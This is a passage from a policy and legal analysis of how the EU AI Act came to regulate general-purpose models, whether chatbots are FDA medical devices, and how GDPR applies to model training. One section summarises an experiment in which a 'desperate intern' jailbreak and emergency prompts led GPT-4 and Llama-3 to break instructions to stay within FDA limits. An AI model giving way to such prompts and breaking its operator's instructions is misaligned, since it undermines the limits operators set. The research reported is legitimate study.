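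The three presidencies gave different answers on whether the company that makes the model or the companies that turn it into products should do the work.

The argument for exempting a model's maker is that nobody can assess a risk without knowing how the model will be used. The hiring experiment by Pagan and colleagues is good evidence for this, since a model's bias depended on whether it was given candidates' CVs as well as their cover letters. Under the French draft, the maker would have had to guess which documents employers would give the model, and make similar guesses for schools, banks and police forces.

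Downstream companies, by contrast, knew how a model would be used but could not inspect it. *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, repeated a warning from ALLAI, a group that promotes responsible AI. ALLAI argued that excluding general-purpose systems from the Act would put the entire burden of compliance on those who used them and could stifle innovation. Several governments had already worried in 2021 that small businesses would struggle with the Act's costs more than large companies would.

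The institute also argued that general-purpose systems, because they are software, can spread into new areas much faster than the EU can pass laws. It therefore wanted the Act to cover them by default, with European companies and the systems' creators sharing responsibility, as quoted in Open Future's *Future of Life Institute’s paper on GPAI* (2022). This is also a serious objection to Annex III, since the Commission could add uses to that list only within the original eight areas.

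In October 2022, ten civil society organisations asked lawmakers to divide duties according to each party's control, resources and capabilities. In their letter, which appears in Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022), they noted that only a handful of companies provided general-purpose systems, and that all of them had enormous computing power and leading researchers. Mozilla took a similar position a month later in *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), arguing that the Commission's framework would place the requirements on either the original provider or the company adapting the system, when preventing harm required both. AlgorithmWatch went further, arguing that risks carried over from a general-purpose model can't be effectively addressed in the products built on it.

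Separating the duties makes much of this dispute easier to resolve. A maker can describe its training data, its tests and the failures it knows about without knowing who will use the model, and the start-up can't produce that information itself. The start-up is the one that should test its hiring tool on real vacancies. France's text therefore required makers to share information they could provide, but its "possible use" rule also required tests they could hardly finish. The Czech text left the Commission to work out both duties. The European Parliament instead wrote a separate article for what it called foundation models, according to a later note from the Council of the EU.

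## How general-purpose models entered the EU AI Act, 2023 to 2024

Gstrein and colleagues report that ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its release. By then the governments in the Council had fixed their negotiating position, which left the Commission to write the rules for general-purpose systems later. The European Parliament had not settled its position, so its members could still respond to ChatGPT. They chose to regulate the underlying model, regardless of how people used it.

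### Parliament's Article 28b

Parliament's members called such a model a foundation model. According to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*, they defined it as an AI model "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. Two committees justified the new duties by citing these models' "growing importance to many downstream applications and systems", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *MEPs' EU AI Act proposals focus on 'foundation models'*.

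The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Its new Article 28b required makers of foundation models to look for risks early, test the models more thoroughly and document how they worked. Gstrein and colleagues say the aim was to catch problems such as language bias during development, regardless of the final application. Makers of generative systems like ChatGPT also had to disclose that AI had produced the content, build in safeguards against illegal content and publish summaries of the copyrighted data they had trained on.

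Under this text, the chatbot's maker would have had duties from the day of release, whether or not it intended the chatbot for hiring. The duties applied even if the maker sold the model only inside a finished product, as the law firm Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI* explains. Fieldfisher thought the duties were so demanding that GPT-3 and Google's PaLM 2 would probably have had to leave the market at once if the committees' May version had already been law.

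Article 28b based duties on the nature of the model instead of a product's use, though the word "designed" kept the developer's intention slightly relevant. It also put every foundation model in one category, so a small company with a modest language model had the same basic duties as OpenAI had for GPT-4, then its most capable model.

### The options in October 2023

Parliament and the Council then had to agree on a single text, with the Commission's help, in meetings known as trilogues. Spain held the Council presidency, and on 17 October it sent the governments' ambassadors a note of possible compromises, published by the Council of the EU. It suggested three overlapping groups and gave provisional figures for the third.

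| Group | What would put a model or system in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| All foundation models | Competence at a wide range of tasks | Document and evaluate the model, inform companies that build on it and let them test it |
| Very capable foundation models | Training compute above a line still to be set | Submit to tests by approved outside experts and independent checks, assess and reduce systemic risks |
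| General-purpose systems used at scale | 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users | Submit to tests by approved outside experts, assess and reduce risks |

The third group would have covered a popular chatbot even if its model was unremarkable. That option had some logic, because a mediocre model that gives 45 million people bad advice may do more harm than a much better one with few users.

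The presidency also tried to close the loophole in France's 2022 draft. Providers of general-purpose systems would have to state whether customers could use them for high-risk purposes. If a provider allowed such a use, the system would have to meet the high-risk requirements for it. If the provider excluded high-risk uses, it would have to detect and prevent them. A provider that excluded hiring, for example, would have had to stop the chatbot from ranking the shop owner's applicants.

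The presidency wanted the second group to cover models that nobody yet fully understood and whose capabilities went beyond the state of the art. It acknowledged that no tools existed to predict or measure those capabilities, so it defined the group by training compute, which researchers were using as a proxy. Compute is easier to measure than capability and tends to rise with it.

The presidency proposed setting the threshold at the amount of compute expected for the best models of 2024 and 2025, so that it would cover the most advanced models when the Act took effect. The threshold was therefore based on a forecast about the industry, and the presidency offered no evidence that models become dangerous at any particular amount of compute.

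It acknowledged weaknesses in the proxy. The research was very recent and covered only language models, and developers were learning to get more out of the same compute. It therefore said that providers should be able to contest the classification, regulators should be able to add models below the threshold, and the Commission should update the threshold as measurement improved.

The note mentioned two further measures, the amount of training data and the number of high-risk applications that companies had built on a model. The second would have tied a model's category to its actual uses, but regulators would have needed every provider of a high-risk system to register which model it used. A model's maker would also have learned the model's category only after customers had built their products, too late for any duty that applies before release.

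### Three governments object

Negotiators seemed close to agreeing on a tiered approach after the trilogue of 24 October, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The main dispute was over who should define the most powerful models. The Council wanted the Commission to do so within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while Parliament wanted such an important decision to be made in the Act itself.

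At a Council working group meeting on 9 November, some governments opposed any regulation of foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. France, Germany and Italy wanted companies to regulate themselves under a code of conduct, with no binding duties or sanctions.

The developers Mistral, in France, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, had lobbied for this change. They feared that regulation would put them at a serious disadvantage against American and Chinese competitors with more money, data and computing power. Opponents of the tiers also argued that rules for models contradicted the Act's risk-based approach. Slovenia had used much the same reasoning in 2021.

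The competitive argument was weaker against a two-tier system than it would have been against Article 28b because, as Taylor Wessing points out, the stricter tier would mainly have affected the leading providers, most of them outside Europe. But a company trying to catch up with OpenAI presumably hopes to build models that would fall into that tier too.

*The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* (Genna, 2024) reports that those who wanted to regulate models used an analogy from telecommunications. They compared a foundation model to a wholesale component that other companies resell in their own products, and argued that a law covering only the finished products would miss part of the production chain.

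The Commission proposed a compromise on 19 November. It replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", kept two tiers and softened the duties. Providers would mainly have to document their models. Those whose models posed a systemic risk, measured at first by compute, would face additional monitoring. Codes of practice would help companies comply.

The Spanish presidency proposed numerical thresholds for the upper tier in a note of 28 November from the Council of the EU. A model would enter the tier if it had "high-impact capabilities", which the law would presume above 10^26 FLOP, or a significant effect on the EU market, presumed once 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. The draft still included duties for general-purpose systems that a deployer could use directly for a high-risk purpose. A footnote explained that a provider who wanted to exclude such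 uses would need technical means, such as making the system refuse certain prompts.

Negotiators revised the November draft over the following week. *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, dated 6 December, lowered the compute threshold for the upper tier by a factor of ten, to 10^25 FLOP, which brought more models into that tier. A model's number of business users no longer placed it there automatically, but became one of several factors for regulators to consider. Standardised model evaluation, which the November draft had required for all general-purpose models, now applied only to the upper tier. The new version also dropped the separate article on general-purpose systems.

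### The December deal

The final trilogue began at 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December 2023. The negotiators settled the rules for general-purpose models during a first session of 22 hours, as Agence Europe reported, and reached a deal on the whole Act shortly before midnight on Friday. The deal included the codes that the three governments had wanted, but only as a way for companies to show that they were meeting binding duties.

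Agence Europe concluded that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. Parliament did prevail on the principle that models should have legal duties of their own, but the duties were much lighter than those in Article 28b, and most of the demanding ones applied only above the compute threshold.

Some governments remained dissatisfied. Genna writes that some discussed reopening the talks, and that four member states may be enough to block a decision in the Council. The governments' ambassadors still approved the text on 2 February 2024. Parliament followed on 13 March, by 523 votes to 46 with 49 abstentions, and the EU published the Act on 12 July, according to European Sources Online. The rules for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025.

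### Systems by use, models by generality and capability

The final Act still sorts AI systems by use, much as the Commission proposed in 2021, but it sorts models by how general and how capable they are.

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and that other companies can build into a variety of products. The definition applies regardless of how the provider releases the model. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

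The definition no longer includes Parliament's word "designed", so a chatbot's maker can't take its model out of the category by advertising it as a homework helper. The difficulty now is deciding how much generality is "significant". In a draft recital of December 2023, the negotiators suggested that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, could display enough generality. The Commission later issued guidance on where the category begins.

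Article 3(66) defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is based on a general-purpose AI model and can serve a variety of purposes, either directly or as part of other systems. The European Commission's *Recital 100* page explains that a system belongs in this category when the model gives it the capability to serve various purposes. The chatbot therefore qualifies, but the start-up's hiring tool probably doesn't if it can only screen applicants, even though it runs on the same model.

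Every provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties, set out on the European Commission's *Article 53* page:

1. Keep technical documentation, including how the company trained and tested the model, and give it to regulators on request.
2. Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act.
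3. Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including requests by rights holders not to use their work.
4. Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

The second duty solves a problem left open in the Council's drafts, because the start-up can now get information from the model's maker even if the maker's terms exclude use in hiring. The final text does not include France's "possible use" rule.

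The first two duties don't apply if a provider releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its parameters and information on its architecture and use. Gstrein and colleagues explain this exception by the assumption that anyone can already get the information. The exception doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties under Article 55. They must evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack.

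A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and able to spread widely. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm, for example to public health or fundamental rights. The December negotiators gave examples in a draft recital, including cyberattacks, models that copy themselves and help with biological weapons.

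It is doubtful whether a chatbot's dangerous insulin advice counts. Millions of people could receive the same bad answer, but weaker models give bad insulin advice too, so the risk is hardly specific to advanced capabilities. But the draft recital listed harmful bias and discrimination, which are no more specific to the best models, so the drafters may not have meant the condition very strictly. In any case, the upper tier is a poor substitute for a medical category, because its duties don't depend on whether anyone asks the model what dose to take.

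### Which side of the line

Under the rule on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators are supposed to establish this with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its provider used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it.

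Engineers estimate training compute with a simple rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Calculating how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, engineers count only the active ones.

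Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is more than three times the legal line. Under the draft of 28 November 2023, with its line at 10^26, the same model would have been well below it. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on the same data, stays under the final line:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

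A model trained on 15 trillion tokens crosses the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The smaller model could also cross it if the company trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

The European Commission's *Recital 111* page explains that the count includes the first training run and all other activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. If the company used roughly 60% as much compute on this additional work as on the first run, the 70-billion-parameter model would pass 10^25 with no increase in parameters.

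Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the provider may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For example, a company whose expensive training run produced a disappointing model could try to show this with test results. Because the provider has to make the case, a regulator can act even if it lacks good tests.

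The Commission can also classify a model below the line, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for this decision:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or substitutes such as cost, time or energy
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
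- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

The last two criteria still concern popularity. Under the November draft, a chatbot with tens of millions of users and a model trained on 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP might have entered the upper tier automatically. It no longer would, but the Commission could put it there. The recital still reads as if a large reach were sufficient, apparently because that wording was left over from the earlier text.

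### Judging the compromise

Before Parliament voted, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023) argued in *ChatGPT and the AI Act* that generative AI didn't fit the Commission's scheme because developers don't build it for a specific context and people can use it on an enormous scale. France, Germany and Italy argued that the law should regulate only uses of AI, because the risk arises there. The final Act's rules for models reflect Helberger and Diakopoulos's point.

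*Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (Hacker, Engel and Mauer, 2023) was closer to the governments' position on this point, though not on self-regulation. It argued that the law should focus on concrete high-risk applications rather than the pre-trained model, with some minimum standards for all large generative models and cooperation between the companies involved. The Spanish presidency in effect replied that companies can't build safe applications on a model they know nothing about. Article 53 comes fairly close to satisfying both sides, since it mostly requires providers to supply information. Article 55 is harder to reconcile with the paper's view, because it requires providers to manage risks before anyone has chosen an application.

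Gstrein and colleagues see the Act as a shift from reactive to proactive governance, with elected legislators setting rules for a technology that a few companies would otherwise steer. But they find its criteria for systemic risk vague and its compute threshold overly precise, and they suspect that the legislators stopped considering technical details and just gave officials the means to investigate the biggest models. They find some reassurance in Annex XIII, which suggests to them that only very large and influential companies need to worry.

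Genna finds the documentation duties reasonable but objects that the definitions of the upper tier are circular. The Act defines systemic risk by high-impact capabilities, and defines those by what the most advanced models can do. In Genna's view, this gives the Commission so much discretion that it could conduct industrial policy by deciding which models to classify. The compute threshold limits that discretion somewhat, because a company can calculate for itself whether its model exceeds it, but the Commission still decides whether to accept a provider's objections and whether to add models below the threshold to the tier.

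The circular definition has the advantage of moving with the technology, because it compares models with the best available. A model that falls far behind no longer meets it. By contrast, the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations is fixed, so as training runs grow, more models that are nowhere near the frontier will cross it. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Until it does, the providers of those models have to notify the Commission and, if they want to avoid the classification, argue that their models do not pose systemic risks.

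## When a chatbot counts as a medical device, 2023 to 2026

The EU created specific duties for providers of general-purpose models, but American device law has no category for models. The FDA can regulate a chatbot only if it is a medical device, which depends mainly on how its maker intends it to be used. A parent can get advice on an insulin dose from a chatbot whose maker has never mentioned insulin. Since 2023, lawyers and medical researchers have disagreed about whether such answers can make a chatbot a medical device when its maker calls it general-purpose.

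### The disagreement in 2023

Gilbert and colleagues argued in 2023 that medical chatbots need approval as medical devices. Robert Califf, then FDA commissioner, also wanted to regulate large language models. According to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Poses New Regulatory Questions for FDA, Medical Industry* (2023), he told a biotechnology convention that the leading companies wanted regulation too but had no good suggestions for how to do it.

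Jesse Atkins, a lawyer who advises device companies, told Bloomberg Law that the FDA would probably never regulate ChatGPT itself because medicine was not its intended use. But Atkins expected the FDA to oversee a similar product if a company sold it to clinicians for diagnosis or treatment decisions. On this view, two products could use the same model and give the same answer, but only the one sold for medical use would be a device.

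Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, thought the FDA had "rather broad authority" and compared chatbots with the genetic tests that 23andMe sold directly to consumers. The FDA decided it could regulate those tests, although some people had argued that they were only an information service. The comparison is a good answer to companies that call a medical product "information". It helps less with a general chatbot, because a genetic testing company chooses which results to report, while a chatbot's users choose the subject.

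### An experiment with the FDA's criteria

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether a chatbot would stay outside the device definition if someone explained the rules to it. They used the versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 available in May and October 2024, so by December 2026 their results described models more than two years old.

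The researchers told each model that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office and that the FDA had not authorised it, because it did not meet the criteria for a device. They said it could therefore only support a health care professional or make recommendations to them, and its advice could not replace or direct their judgment. The instructions added that a specific diagnosis or treatment directive would break these rules, especially in an emergency.

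Each model then received three requests in each of five medical settings. The first asked for advice on preventive care. The second described an emergency, either cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), stroke or opioid overdose. The third was a jailbreak, a message designed to make a model break its instructions, in which the sender claimed to be "just an intern" who didn't know what to do. The researchers ran every sequence five times, which gave 25 answers per model for each type of request. They then repeated the experiment with longer instructions that included 48 examples copied from FDA guidance.

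On preventive care, all the final answers stayed within the rules. Llama-3 began to give device-like advice in four of its runs with the shorter instructions, but quickly replaced the text with a refusal. The other requests produced device-like answers at these rates:

| Request | Instructions | GPT-4 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Rules only | 100% | 52% |
| Emergency | Rules and 48 examples | 100% | 52% |
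| "Desperate intern" | Rules only | 80% | 36% |
| "Desperate intern" | Rules and 48 examples | 68% | 76% |

The examples did not change the overall rates in emergencies. The intern's plea had no consistent effect. Each figure is based on only 25 answers, so some of the variation is probably chance.

Some of the advice was suitable only for trained clinicians, such as giving intravenous antibiotics for sepsis. Other answers recommended things a bystander should do, such as giving naloxone for an opioid overdose. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate. That is hard to reconcile with their table of examples, in which Llama-3 recommends aspirin for anaphylaxis and opioid overdose, neither of which aspirin treats.

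The experiment is good evidence that written instructions did not reliably keep these two models within the FDA's criteria. It does not show that either model was a medical device, because the researchers deliberately counted what the models did regardless of what their makers intended. They also measured the answers against nonbinding guidance and did not test the models in real clinical work. In the emergency scenarios, a model could pass only by withholding specific instructions from someone whose patient was in cardiac arrest, which few people would want a chatbot to do.

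The insulin test by Healey and colleagues showed that newer models still give specific treatment advice. But the models had no instruction to stay outside the device definition, so the test doesn't replicate the earlier experiment.

Weissman and colleagues suggested two ways to regulate such products. Engineers could find better methods of confining a model to its FDA-authorised use, or the FDA could create an authorisation for "generalized" decision support that isn't tied to particular conditions. They acknowledged that nobody knows how best to assess the safety of a device with such a broad purpose. They also pointed out that the FDA has no category for AI meant to help a bystander in an emergency.

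### The guidance of January 2026

On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support and on wellness products without asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, considered this unusual for such substantial changes. The FDA reissued the decision support guidance on 29 January with a minor correction.

The new guidance left the Cures Act's four criteria for decision support software alone, since they are in the statute, but changed how the FDA applies them:

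1. The software must not analyse medical images, signals or patterns. The FDA now explains that occasional measurements, such as routine vital signs at an appointment, generally do not form a pattern. Readings from a continuous glucose monitor still do.
2. The software must work with medical information. The 2022 guidance limited this to the kind of information that clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients. The new version also accepts less familiar information if its relevance has support from well-understood and accepted sources.
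3. The software must support a professional's decision. In 2022 the FDA treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation or a risk score for a specific disease. A specific output or directive still fails this criterion, but the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.
4. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation. The FDA now accepts a more general summary of how the software works. Software for urgent decisions still fails, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review.

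The change to the third criterion matters most. For example, the FDA will not enforce the device rules against software that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event from ordinary clinical data, but the rules apply if the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA did not define "clinically appropriate", which leaves developers unsure what the exception covers.

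It also notes that the FDA did not change its interpretation of the statute. Software with a single output is still legally a device, and Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA can withdraw its leniency whenever it considers that necessary. The National Law Review reports that in January 2025 the agency rejected a petition and defended some of the positions it relaxed a year later.

None of these changes helped companies that sell software to patients. The FDA still says that software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. One of its examples is software that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose from food, blood sugar and expected physical activity. An app sold to do what the parent asked of the chatbot would therefore be a device.

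The FDA's guidance *General Wellness* (2026) covers low-risk products whose makers intend them only to encourage a healthy lifestyle. Makers can mention a disease in limited terms, such as by claiming that a balanced diet "may help living well with type 2 diabetes". The FDA had earlier told WHOOP, which makes a wearable that estimates blood pressure, that such estimates were "inherently associated" with diagnosis. The main change in the new guidance is that a non-invasive sensor that estimates blood pressure or even blood glucose can now count as a wellness product, if its maker intends it solely for wellness and meets some further conditions.

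The FDA does not treat a product as a wellness product if its advertising, interface or functions include treatment guidance meant to direct medical care, even if it is labeled as one. The agency mentions medication dosing as a treatment decision, so a chatbot that suggests insulin doses would be very unlikely to qualify.

Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, described a more lenient policy in interviews. In Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*, he said that companies could sell software "simply providing information" without FDA regulation, as long as they did not claim it was medical grade. MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools* quoted him as saying of ChatGPT and Google that "we're not going to outrun that lion". The FDA would not shut down such a product over one inaccurate result, but would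 guard against "major safety concerns".

Makary's test depends largely on how a company words its marketing. In law, that wording is only one kind of evidence of intended use, so a company could pass Makary's test and still be selling an unauthorised device.

Wellness software is also left unregulated partly by law and partly by FDA policy. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* explains that the statute excludes lifestyle software unrelated to disease, while the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules against software that links a healthy lifestyle to a disease.

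| Software | Status in law | FDA policy in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a doctor several treatment options and their basis | Not a device if it meets all four criteria | No device rules to enforce |
| Gives a doctor the only appropriate option | Device | Does not intend to enforce the rules |
| Tracks sleep and mentions no disease | Not a device | No device rules to enforce |
| Tracks sleep, which "may help living well with anxiety" | Possibly a device | Does not intend to examine it |
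| Calculates insulin doses for patients | Device | Enforces the rules |
| General chatbot that suggests an insulin dose when asked | Depends on intended use | Commissioner favoured leaving it alone |

### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health the day after the FDA issued its guidance. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes a separate space within ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health. The company suggested using it to understand test results, prepare for appointments, plan diet and exercise, and compare insurance. It said the product would support medical care rather than replace it, and that "it is not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

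OpenAI first offered the service to a small group of users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* describes a later version called Health in ChatGPT. OpenAI's competitors face the same legal question. Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare, announced on 11 January, also lets users connect their records, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital*.

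Some uses OpenAI suggests are close to diagnosis. A user might ask what a cholesterol result means, then whether it explains their chest pain. The FDA regulates software function by function, but the same model answers both questions, so there is no separate diagnostic function for the FDA to review or OpenAI to lock.

### Whether a disclaimer settles intended use

In May 2026 Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, a student fellow and a law student at Harvard, argued that OpenAI's disclaimer was not enough to avoid regulation. Their article for the Petrie-Flom Center, *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, points out that the FDA can also consider a product's design, the circumstances of its distribution and what its maker knows about how customers use it. Martin and Peile expect people to consult ChatGPT Health about a lingering cough or a worrying blemish to avoid the time and cost of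 seeing a doctor. They argue that if OpenAI has not built in restrictions to prevent this, the omission is an intentional part of the design.

A disclaimer doesn't settle a product's intended use, as the case of the Duluth shop that sold drugs as bath salts shows. A company's knowledge of how people use its product can also be evidence of intent. The FDA's 2021 rule protects companies that merely know about off-label use, but that protection doesn't extend to use by patients. OpenAI knows that people bring medical questions to ChatGPT, since it reports that more than 230 million people a week ask about health and wellness. But that figure includes questions about exercise and diet, and knowing about a use doesn't prove intent.

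The argument that OpenAI didn't restrict medical use is weaker. Most general tools lack such restrictions, so the same reasoning could make a search engine a medical device. The features that OpenAI added are better evidence. It built a connection to medical records and worked with more than 260 physicians on matters such as how urgently the model should tell users to see a clinician. The advertising also matters. Information Age's *Would you trust ChatGPT with your medical data?* reports that marketing material showed users asking for ways to relieve symptoms, which is hard to distinguish from asking about treatment.

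OpenAI could reasonably reply that the Duluth shop's disclaimer was plainly false, whereas many uses of ChatGPT Health fit its disclaimer. Somebody could use it for years to prepare for appointments without asking for a diagnosis. The involvement of physicians doesn't prove that the company is practising medicine, because a careful publisher of health information would also consult them. A court could plausibly decide either way.

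Industry groups want the FDA to respect the limits of the statute. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include developers of general-purpose models, asked the agency in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) not to use the word "device" for software outside the legal definition. That request does little to resolve the dispute over ChatGPT Health, which is about whether the product meets the definition.

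In *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win*, Stinson (2026) argues that the FDA's restraint is good for consumers. One example is Doctronic, an AI service for prescription refills in Utah. Stinson writes that the FDA has not intervened largely because it does not regulate the practice of medicine. That could limit the agency's power as chatbots take over more of a doctor's work. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts already question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

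Martin and Peile say that the FDA should be obliged to act, which goes further than the statute. The section that the Cures Act added to the device law expressly preserves the agency's discretion not to enforce the rules against a device, as the FDA notes in its wellness guidance. The FDA can therefore choose not to enforce them against ChatGPT Health, even if it is a device.

### The FDA's response up to December 2026

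As of early December 2026, the FDA does not appear to have taken any public enforcement action against ChatGPT Health. On 18 August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper changes no policy and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA received hundreds of comments but had not yet developed its policy in November, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026).

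Although the FDA has not acted against ChatGPT Health, it has not ruled that the product falls outside device law, and the policy behind its inaction may not last. Makary resigned in May, and the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, has submitted a resignation effective 4 December. *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reports that Sara Brenner will take over as acting commissioner. A new commissioner could pursue health chatbots without a change in the statute, just as the FDA under Makary abandoned its position on WHOOP without one.

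Courts may consider chatbots' medical advice before the FDA does. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health problems.

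## Data protection and banking rules, 2023 to 2026

Data protection authorities and bank supervisors had an easier start with chatbots than the FDA, because their rules applied before anyone had settled what a chatbot was for. European data protection law applies whenever an organisation handles personal data, and American supervisors can examine a bank whatever software it runs. In both regimes, purpose matters later, when an organisation has to comply. It must say what it wants personal data for, and a bank was expected to check that a model works for the job it does there. General-purpose models were therefore covered from the start, but their makers and users struggled to comply.

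### Purpose limitation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Under Article 5(1)(b), organisations may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", and may not then use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. A clinic that takes a patient's phone number to confirm appointments can't pass it to a gym. An organisation that wants to reuse data without consent generally has to consider how closely the new purpose relates to the old one, how sensitive the data are, and how the reuse could affect the people concerned.

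Britain kept this principle after leaving the EU. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains in its *Generative AI second call for evidence* that other duties depend on the principle. For example, an organisation may use only the data necessary for its purpose. The developer of a tumour detector needs brain scans but not the patients' home addresses. The developer of a general-purpose model can argue that almost any text might help with some future task, so the necessity test excludes very little.

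Another problem is that people may not expect how their data will be used. Suppose a mother asked an online forum in 2012 how to manage her son's diabetes. A developer later copies the forum to train a model, and a start-up uses the model to build a hiring tool. The mother could not have expected her post to be used this way, and the developer could not have specified this use when it copied the post. Cripps, a British law firm, told the ICO that purpose limitation was extremely important but that the "old (twentieth century) way" of applying it could not work for generative AI.

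### Italy's case against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a data breach let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency ban ten days later. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after giving users more information and more control over their data.

The Garante kept investigating, and in December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. It also ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the Garante alleged that OpenAI had not notified it of the data breach, had no legal basis for training its models, had an inadequate privacy policy, did not verify users' ages and had failed to run an earlier campaign it had ordered.

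The Garante challenged the training under the rule that every use of personal data needs a legal basis, such as consent or a "legitimate interest", rather than under purpose limitation. That was probably the easier case to bring, because the Garante didn't have to establish how specific the purpose of a general-purpose model must be.

The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The court considered only whether Italy had the power to impose the penalty. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment normally leads cross-border cases. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment in February 2024, nine months before the Italian decision. The Garante argued that it could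 still punish earlier breaches, but the court held that the whole case should have moved to Ireland.

ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations. Three years after the ban, the Italian proceedings had produced no ruling on whether OpenAI trained its models lawfully.

### One purpose or several

The Irish authority had already asked for help with the underlying questions. In response, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, adopted *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* on 17 December 2024.

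Much of the opinion concerns legitimate interests. A company that relies on this legal basis must identify a lawful, clearly articulated and real interest, show that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and check that people's own interests and rights don't override it. The Board lists developing a conversational agent to assist users as a possible interest. This is barely narrower than "an assistant for everyday tasks", so a developer apparently doesn't need to list every use of a chatbot to pass the first step. The last step is harder because authorities may ask whether people could have expected their data to train a model, given the model's potential further uses.

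The Board said little about purpose. It left authorities to decide case by case whether developing and deploying a model are separate purposes. It also expressly did not analyse when a new purpose is compatible with the original one, which is the question the mother's forum post raises most directly.

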